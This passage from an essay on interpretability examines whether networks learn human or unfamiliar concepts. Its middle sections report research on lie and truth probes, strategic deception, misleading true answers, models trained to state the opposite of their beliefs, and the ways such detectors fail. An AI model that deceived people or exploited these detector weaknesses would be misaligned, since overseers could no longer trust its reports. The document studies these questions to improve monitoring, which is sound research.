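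The list of named concepts may also leave out familiar ones. Using 22 attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga's leak-free model identified fewer than half of the birds, while Koh and colleagues' independently trained model identified 76% using 112. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but many of the missing concepts were plainly familiar ones, such as beak shapes and wing colours. In Parisini and colleagues' tasks, the missing concepts were the intensity of a feeling and a pattern on a wing. A language model's behaviour may likewise depend on thousands of small factors that are each easy to name but that no one has listed together.

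Unexplained behaviour is therefore weak evidence for an unfamiliar concept until researchers have improved the method and added the obvious missing concepts. Better evidence would be a specific feature that reappears across training runs, changes the output when researchers intervene on it, and remains hard to describe after people have studied it. Possible examples in image classifiers are patterns of pixels that predict the right label but mean nothing to people.

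## Human concepts a model lacks or holds differently

A network can also lack a concept that people have, or hold it in a different form. This matters most when people want to monitor a model for something they can name. For example, a probe for lying can work only if something in the model's activations reliably accompanies lying. Having a concept is also a matter of degree. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and so has learned only part of the concept of addition.

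### Four tests for having a concept

Freiesleben describes what concepts do rather than defining them. They sort things, so "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to a bus. They also give people abilities, so a child who has learned addition can solve new sums. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, separates a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. For Räz, representing the meaning of "cat" includes representing how it relates to other concepts, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network could sort photos of cats perfectly without representing these relations.

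These accounts suggest four tests, from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

1. *Readout.* A probe can read the concept from the network's activations.
2. *Use.* The network relies on this information, so changing it changes the output accordingly.
3. *Sorting.* The network applies the concept to new and odd cases as people do.
4. *Inference.* The concept supports the conclusions that people draw from it.

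A network can pass the first test and fail the second, as the object-counting vision models did in their final layer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, adopt Harding's further condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. If "cat" meant whatever activates a certain unit, that unit could never mistake a fox for a cat.

Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Bau and colleagues developed *network dissection*, which compares the part of a picture that most activates a unit with the part labelled as, say, an airplane. In a network trained only to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, they found units that seemed to detect airplanes. Räz takes such cases as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, since an airplane is a clue to both kinds of scene.

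Freiesleben is less impressed. The method's score is the overlap of the two regions divided by the total area they cover. The best examples scored at most 0.3, and a score of 0.04 was enough for a unit to count as a detector. If each region covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels meets that threshold (8/192 ≈ 0.042). In one network, as many as 37 units counted as airplane detectors. When researchers later removed units, performance on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts but probably don't store them in single units.

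Image classifiers can also fail the third test badly. One classified a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. Freiesleben suggests that such networks don't rank features by importance as people do. Even if the noise gave the panda's fur a gibbon-like texture, its shape should be enough to identify it as a panda.

### What the researcher's labels contribute

Network dissection can only find concepts on a fixed list. Räz points out that the best match on a list may still be wrong, because the right concept may be missing from it. People who inspect the pictures themselves aren't limited to a list, but they can also choose the wrong concept, since the same part of a picture fits many descriptions. Where people see an airplane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Only unusual objects, such as a steel pipe with a ladder attached, fit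 one description but not the other.

Methods that define a concept by examples have a similar weakness, which is why pinstripes came first when researchers sorted pictures by TCAV's "CEO" direction. Better comparison pictures solve only part of the problem. In Freiesleben's example, a direction labelled "basketball" might really represent "orange". Adding pumpkins to the comparison pictures would rule this out, but the direction might still represent "ball". The method can therefore tell apart only the concepts that its examples separate, whatever concept the researcher had in mind when choosing the label. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures, which should make it easier to control what varies.

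### Probes for truth

Truth is a useful test case because everyone has the concept and a reliable probe for it would be valuable. Levinstein and Herrmann used Meta's language model LLaMA 30b to repeat an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell. They ran short statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" through the model and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. They tested each probe on a topic missing from its training data. Accuracy at the fourth-to-last layer ranged from 73% for animals to 97% for capitals, although the statements about capitals overlapped with those about cities.

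Adding a "not" to statements made the probes much less accurate. Probes that were 82% accurate on scientific facts were only 37% accurate on negated versions of such facts. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 77% to 46%. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A score of 37% suggests that the probes tended to rate sentences as if the "not" were absent, and so to rate a sentence such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true.

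Levinstein and Herrmann made the training data more varied by adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes were trained on the positive version of every negated fact in the test, but their accuracy on the negated facts rose only slightly, to 57%.

Better data might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper difficulty. Researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute to train a probe, and among such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to check online or accepted by scientists. Researchers can rule out some of these properties by choosing better examples. But to separate truth from what scientists accept, they would need true statements that scientists reject, and they could not label those with any confidence.

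A method that needs no labels has a similar problem. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), by Burns and colleagues, gives a probe pairs of statements in which one is the negation of the other. If the probe assigns them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, so it is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues often exceeded 80% accuracy with this method. With LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were only 50 to 57% accurate. In the fourth layer from the end, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving statements without a "not" an average of 0.99 and statements with one an average of 0.01.

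The formula can't exclude such solutions because it tests only for coherence. The property "true and commonly believed" would also satisfy it, since the probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property always add up to 1.

Later results are more encouraging. *Truth is universal* (2024) addresses the failure on negation with a classifier that is 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in only some models, with clearer directions in more capable ones, especially for negated statements. The failure in LLaMA 30b, a model from 2023, may therefore be weak evidence about newer models. The argument about rival properties still applies to newer models because it concerns the data, not the model.

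### A truth direction that reverses

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect "the answer the model is supposed to give". Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each paired once with "Yes" and once with "No". They trained a probe on the activations at the answer word to separate right answers from wrong ones.

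The margin for each new question is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores −1, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the margins became negative. The direction had apparently tracked the expected answer, which is usually the true one. A direction for ethical answers also reversed.

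Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that follows the facts whichever answer the model is supposed to give. They tested it by replaying a conversation in which a model discusses the power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian spiritual traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. The margins stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but was still 95% on general facts.

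A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, both when the researchers replayed another model's answers and when Gemma wrote its own. That case is less clear, because people disagree about the right answers.

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains the conversation's effect better than a change in the model's beliefs does. When they replayed an argument in which two copies of a model debated whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. The direction may therefore represent what is true according to the character the model is playing.

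This direction passes the readout test in short, ordinary contexts. It is unknown whether the model uses it, because the probe read activations after the researchers had supplied an answer. In separate experiments, steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The direction fails the sorting test because it does not track truth stably, whereas an actor playing a liar can still tell which lines are false. But the study covered only a few conversations, and the model may represent truth in another, stable way. The effect was weaker in a smaller Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

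### Deception as a relation

Whether a statement is deceptive, unlike whether it is true, depends on what the speaker believes and wants the listener to believe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something.

They use examples from animals to separate strategic deception from simpler kinds. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Its answers could be word for word the same as a strategic liar's, so a probe trained on them might not detect strategic deception, the kind people worry about most.

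To tell such cases apart, researchers need to know what a model believes. Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming it has one helps predict its behaviour. Researchers can often guess what an animal wants, such as food, and infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are further statements.

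Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. One test prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the US president asks about a security breach that the agent has reason to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. The test would score this as dishonest, although a novelist who writes a liar's lines isn't lying. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was hard to talk out of this, which they interpret as a real change of belief, and if they're right, Gemini wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen.

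Even if researchers could label every example of deception correctly, a model might have no single feature for it. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can recognise this pattern and plan for it, but the program may have no part that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a separate search through possible moves. They don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a common internal cause.

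### Misleading without lying

Many researchers try to detect deception by looking for lies, meaning statements that a model represents as false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that people can deceive by saying something true. In a US court case, an examiner asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. Bronston answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it hid the fact that he had also had personal accounts.

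Berger wrote an honest answer, a false answer and a true but misleading answer to each of 97 questions. For example, a misleading answer to a question about Broadcom's current industry might be "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs." When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth for 74 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67, and Mistral 7B for only 22.

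Berger then trained probes to recognise false statements, either on single sentences or on sentences that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table shows how often each probe classed an answer as deceptive:

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | single sentences | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
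| Gemma 2 9B | single sentences | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | single sentences | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | dialogues | 65% | 83% | 19% |

The probes trained on single sentences missed about half of the misleading truths, and those trained on dialogues missed fewer. But a perfect truth probe would flag misleading truths no more often than honest answers, since both are true. These probes flagged them far more often, so they had evidently learned something besides truth. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have learned to detect deceptiveness. They may also have responded to something simpler, such as whether an answer addresses the question.

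Berger's proposal for future work fits the structure of deception better. One probe would read what the model represents as true, and another would read what it represents the listener as believing. An output would count as deceptive if the model represents it as giving the listener a false belief. This method would require both representations to work like beliefs in the model, which Berger considers unproven.

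Lie detectors may still help with misleading truths if someone asks the right follow-up question. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning a model after each test and applying the detector to its replies. If someone had asked Bronston directly about personal accounts, he would have had to admit to them, lie or refuse to answer.

However, current detectors are unreliable even for lies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked their beliefs by reading their written reasoning. On these models, the activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with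 a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had verified the beliefs from the same kind of text.

A feature that controls deceptive outputs would be stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it would not show where the goal behind the deception came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the goal may have come from the prompt or from training. In that case, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has a further goal of its own.

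### How people and models rate words

Ordinary words allow broader comparisons, because psychologists have collected people's ratings of thousands of them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two collections with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models received matching instructions and rated the words in four separate rounds.

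The ratings covered 18 properties. Seven, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind, did not refer directly to the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the torso.

On most of the first seven properties, the models' average ratings had a rank correlation above 0.5 with people's. Correlations were significantly weaker for the senses and for actions. Since people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues checked whether each model resembled individual people less than those people resembled each other. Testing four models on the first seven properties gave 28 comparisons. In 16 of these, including all seven for GPT-4, they found no evidence that the model was further from people. The same was true of 4 of the 24 comparisons for the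 senses and 2 of the 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

They also compared how close the ratings place words to one another. Pasta and roses may both score highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles when all the senses are considered together. The models again matched people best on the first seven properties. The two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses but much worse on actions, while the two Google models did much worse on both.

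GPT-3.5 and PaLM agreed closely with people on emotion and imagery even though they had learned only from text. The gap for the senses and actions suggests that text gives a model less information about them. Models also trained on images were closer to people on properties related to vision, which fits this explanation, though they may have differed from the text-only models in other ways too.

A gap between human and model ratings doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented colours much as sighted people do, so a person can have a concept without the usual experience. Some of the gap may also be easy to close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of how words relate to the senses and actions.

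Ratings mostly test the fourth ability, drawing the conclusions that people draw, and only when the model is asked to do so. A model may correctly rate how strongly a rose smells without using that information when it writes about roses. Testing whether it does use it would require intervening on its activations.

People don't share a single set of concepts either. Räz describes research by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found that languages have different numbers of colour categories, and that the boundaries between these categories closely match those predicted by a theory of efficient communication. A model that separated blue from green in a different place from English speakers might therefore agree with speakers of another language.

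### When a search finds nothing

Researchers sometimes look for a concept in a model and don't find it. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Merullo and colleagues of how the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent relations. Merullo's team found linear representations of relations whose two members often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not of relations whose members seldom do, such as a company and its chief executive.

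The models may not have learned enough about chief executives to represent the relation. Or they might store each company's chief executive as a separate fact, without a general direction for "chief executive of". They might also represent the relation non-linearly, or in a layer the researchers didn't search. Räz cites evidence that networks can spread features over several neighbouring layers. The researchers might also have chosen the wrong labels, as happened when others looked for black and white stones in OthelloGPT.

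Searching single units is even less conclusive. Freiesleben reports experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who trained image classifiers while discouraging their units from responding more to some classes than to others. This could improve the networks' performance, so a network can recognise a class well without a unit that specialises in it.

Testing a model's behaviour is a good first step towards better evidence. If a model can't answer questions about a relation however they are worded, it probably hasn't learned the relation. If it answers well, a failed search for the relation inside the model more likely reflects the limits of the search method. Lampinen and colleagues ran a similar check when they tried to repeat their work with Qwen3 14B. The model couldn't reliably answer the more specific questions even without a preceding conversation, so they did not use it to test whether such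 a conversation reverses the truth direction.

Researchers could also test the search method. They could train a copy of GPT-J on companies and their chief executives until it correctly answers questions with new wordings and combinations, then repeat the search on the copy. If they found a direction in the copy, failing to find one in the original would be much stronger evidence that the original hadn't learned the relation. If they found none in the copy, the method may be unable to detect this relation even in a model that has learned it.

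## Machine concepts with no human counterpart

A network may use distinctions that people lack, but "lack" can mean several things:

- *Unnamed*: people have no word for the distinction yet, though they might recognise it as soon as someone pointed it out.
- *Hard to learn*: people could come to use the distinction, but only with effort, as radiologists learn to read x-rays.
- *Out of reach*: nobody could ever grasp the distinction, however well someone explained it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "alien concepts" are of this kind.

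People can see a distinction without having a word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, but English speakers can see the difference too. A feature that nobody can label, or a move by a game-playing program that baffles commentators, shows at most that a distinction is unnamed. People often cite such cases as signs of concepts humans can't understand, but that claim would need much stronger evidence.

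### The argument from where researchers look

In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that researchers should look for distinctions that a language model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations*.

Their argument starts from the difference between locating a representation and interpreting it. Researchers who find a direction in a model's activations can number it, record when it is active, change it and measure the effects before anyone knows what it stands for.

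Pierucci and colleagues also point out that most methods are suited to finding familiar concepts. With probes, TCAV and network dissection, researchers choose the concepts in advance. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs) they don't, but they usually judge SAEs by whether people can name the features. The design of neural networks doesn't favour human concepts. Mathematicians have proved that networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and the proofs don't require people to understand those functions. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that researchers' findings may be familiar more because of their methods than because of the models. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe.

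The search's bias toward familiar concepts is a good reason not to infer that all of a model's concepts are familiar, but it isn't evidence of what the search missed. Some of the evidence for familiar concepts also didn't come from such a search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer takes in whole activations, whatever they contain, and its English texts recovered most of the variance in them. The rest could be noise, familiar details that the texts left out, or something unfamiliar.

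Pierucci and colleagues also use the letter H differently from Kim, who treats H and M as overlapping sets. Their H is the part of M that people can interpret:

H ⊆ M and X = M \ H

where X is the set of xeno-representations. Their H therefore corresponds to the overlap in Kim's picture, and human concepts that the model lacks do not appear at all.

It is less clear whether X includes distinctions that people have not named or find hard to learn, or only those they cannot represent. Pierucci and colleagues contrast xeno-representations with ideas that people can understand once they hear them, and describe the stronger possibility of a concept that "humans are themselves incapable of representing". Yet they also hope that researchers will translate some xeno-representations and eventually understand them, which would mean that these were only unnamed or hard to learn. All their examples are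 hypothetical. One is a feature that makes distant tokens more likely to share a letter, which they say people could describe completely.

### Counting distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has more possible properties than people have descriptions. They count any set of internal states as a *property*, so three states give 2³ = 8 properties, including the empty set. If there are infinitely many states, there are more properties than finite descriptions.

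To see why, sort every possible description by length and then alphabetically, which gives a numbered list. Pick an endless series of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Now define a property P by the rule that state zₙ has P exactly when description number *n* does not apply to it. P differs from the first description at z₁, from the second at z₂, and from every other description somewhere. No description on the list picks it out. (The rule itself is no exception, because it refers to the whole list and so belongs to a richer language than the one on the list.)

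The proof is correct, but it counts every possible distinction, and a model uses very few of them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most properties are arbitrary divisions of activation space. The same proof applies to a thermostat. If temperature varies continuously, there are more sets of temperatures than descriptions, but the thermostat uses only one of these sets, such as "below 19 degrees". The proof would also apply to a model whose concepts were all human, so the count can't be evidence that a model has xeno-representations.

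Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and each has a finite description, if only a list of its members. Pierucci and colleagues accept this but reply that most of these descriptions would be too long to use. That is true of arbitrary properties, but any distinction a network draws has a much shorter complete description, consisting of the program, the weights and a note of which number to read. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, this takes about 16 gigabytes. Nobody could list the states of even one layer of 4,000 16-bit numbers, because there could be up to 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them.

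Every distinction the network computes can therefore be described. People can't follow a 16-gigabyte description, and it is an open question whether a shorter one exists that they could understand. Counting possible properties doesn't help answer that question.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides better evidence, because researchers have extracted candidate concepts from a network and tested whether people could learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

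AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions on which two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned late. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction *v* that separated them:

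minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the better and the worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the activations after the first and second moves are (2, 5) and (3, 1) in the better line, and (1, 5) and (1, 4) in the worse line. The direction (1, 0) fits, because 2 is greater than 1 and 3 is greater than 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second move, because 1 is less than 4. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

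A direction found this way may fit one position by accident or express something players already know, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was *teachable*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more this way than by training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

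To test whether a concept was novel, they tried to reconstruct its vector *v* twice, once from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for its own games and once from those for human games. They kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones.

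Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles and tried new puzzles. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

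Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, so that several moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

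Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The concept was new because it combined these ideas in positions where doing so goes against human principles. Schut and colleagues tried to describe it in words, but they warn that any label would oversimplify it and that what its examples have in common is not immediately clear.

The experiment's weakest point is that it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. The student networks trained on random positions showed how much of a student's progress came from general practice, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The grandmasters' gains might partly reflect a new readiness to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept because it had only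 four participants.

The novelty filter also compares games, so a plan that people understand but rarely get to play could pass as novel. Still, the results suggest that some of AlphaZero's concepts had no name and were hard to learn. They give no sign that any was impossible for people to learn, even the five on which nobody improved, because each of those was taught to only one person in a short time with a handful of examples.

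### Patterns that people miss in pictures

*Adversarial examples* are pictures with tiny changes that fool an image classifier, such as a picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of them exploit real patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures. Researchers had long treated them as malfunctions.

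They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, say for cats and dogs, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over pictures and ρ is some positive number. It is *robust* if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to each picture:

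E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some positive γ. Suppose a feature is usually +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but an invisible change can shift it by 2. It is useful for ordinary pictures, but an adversary can make a cat's value look like a dog's. Training that rewards only accuracy gives a network no reason to avoid such a *non-robust* feature.

To test whether these features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

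1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an existing classifier calls the picture a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on many such pictures, then test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the new classifier correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. A classifier trained normally got 95.3% right, and guessing would get 10%. If the tiny changes were meaningless, the new classifier should have done badly.

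In a harder version, every class had a fixed false label, so all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network that relied on what people see would learn to call real dogs cats. The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photos.

Different networks also seem to pick up many of the same patterns, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with false labels, the designs that learned the most were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

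They conclude that as long as models rely on such features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. The experiment supports this for explanations that omit these features. But it demonstrates a whole class of them at once and doesn't isolate a single distinction that researchers could then try to explain.

### Foreign features or artefacts

Non-robust features may be less foreign than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network would be relying on familiar clues that an adversary could alter without anyone noticing.

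Other work questions how widely this account applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful beyond the classification task. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

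*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects the remaining cases to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, yet people expect emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine's explanation was that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. This makes it reasonable to trust familiar concepts, but it doesn't show that only those concepts predict the future. Networks have a different history and might pick up other reliable regularities.

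According to Buckner, non-robust features might be either real aspects of the world that people can't perceive or artefacts of the method, like the flare that a camera lens adds to a photo. Artefacts can be useful for prediction too. A lens flare reliably indicates a bright light, although no object in the scene has its shape. Buckner thinks standard tests can't separate the two, because they measure only how well a feature predicts labels on new data. He calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning.

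Whether a feature reflects something real or is an artefact matters most to scientists who want to learn about the world from a network. Anyone trying to predict the network's behaviour has to account for the feature either way, because an artefact that the network stably uses is still a machine concept.

Buckner also reports evidence that people can perceive at least some of the patterns networks use, though they wouldn't normally use them to decide what a picture shows. Some altered pictures can fool people who see them only briefly. Zhou and Firestone showed people images that networks had confidently misclassified, many of which looked like nonsense. When asked which label a computer would choose, people did better than chance on most of the images.

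### Chess layers, proteins and proofs

The evidence about concepts in more recent, more capable systems is less direct. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) stud​ies a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. The paper reports that human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. It describes the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien" representations.

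The fall in accuracy shows that these human concepts became harder to read. The deeper layers may have dropped information no longer needed to choose a move, or may hold it in a different form, as OthelloGPT did with the colours of the stones. To justify the word "alien", researchers would have to identify what the deeper layers represent instead.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay, predicts that unfamiliar concepts will appear mainly in theoretical subjects and specialised tasks, where people keep replacing their own concepts with more useful ones. Concepts in physics, for example, have changed far more since ancient Greece than the concept of a dog has. The essay suggests that for everyday objects there may be no better clues than the ones people already use, although Ilyas and colleagues' classifiers found additional ones.

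Buckner raises protein folding as a possible example. Networks predict the shapes of proteins well, perhaps by using interactions too complex for people to follow. But we can't tell from accurate predictions alone which distinctions a network used to make them.

The same problem affects the recent results in mathematics that Pierucci and colleagues cite. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about distances between points, and outside mathematicians checked and analysed the argument. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents had produced it, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. These proofs are written in a language people invented, so they can at least be described in human terms. A mathematician may be able to check every step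 without seeing why a proof works, but that doesn't show whether the models used unfamiliar concepts to find it. Answering that question requires evidence from their activations.

### Whether a wholly foreign set of concepts makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts is incoherent. His argument was about languages. If some speakers had concepts so different from ours that we couldn't translate anything they said, many of their sentences would still have to be true for their language to describe the world at all. But we understand truth in another language through translation. We know what it takes for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" to be true because we know that it is true if, and only if, snow is white. Without any translation, Davidson thought, we have no idea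 what we are claiming when we call a language "true but untranslatable".

Davidson argued that to interpret strangers, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. When one of their sentences still sounds wrong, they may have a different concept or a mistaken belief, and nothing forces us to choose one explanation over the other. Similarly, if a feature labelled "bird" is active on bats, the feature may represent a broader concept than "bird", or the model may have misclassified bats.

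Davidson's argument is strongest against the idea that machine concepts (M) and human concepts (H) don't overlap at all. Pierucci and colleagues instead expect a large overlap and ask about the machine concepts outside it. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, researchers can also intervene on an activation to show that a model uses a distinction they haven't yet translated.

Thomas Nagel attacked Davidson's conclusion more directly in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but it would still be true, and other beings might likewise understand truths that we cannot. A defender of Davidson can reply that we understand this example only because we already grasp relativity. Even so, the example makes it hard to rule out by argument alone that some concepts are beyond human reach.

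### What training should produce

Training gives a more practical reason to expect overlap. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and much of what they must predict depends on distinctions people make. Developers then train them further on human instructions and ratings. AlphaZero learned human chess concepts even without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that a method that didn't start from human labels also found several interpretable factors in AlphaZero's activations. This finding partly answers the objection that researchers find familiar concepts only because they look for them.

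Human text can also contain regularities that its writers never noticed, and later training may move a model away from human language. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who trained agents to communicate in ordinary language and then rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents still found each other's messages useful, but the messages drifted away from normal usage. This is only indirect evidence about internal concepts, because the drift was in the messages, but it suggests that training on human text doesn't guarantee human concepts once the goal changes.

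### Whether models converge, and on what

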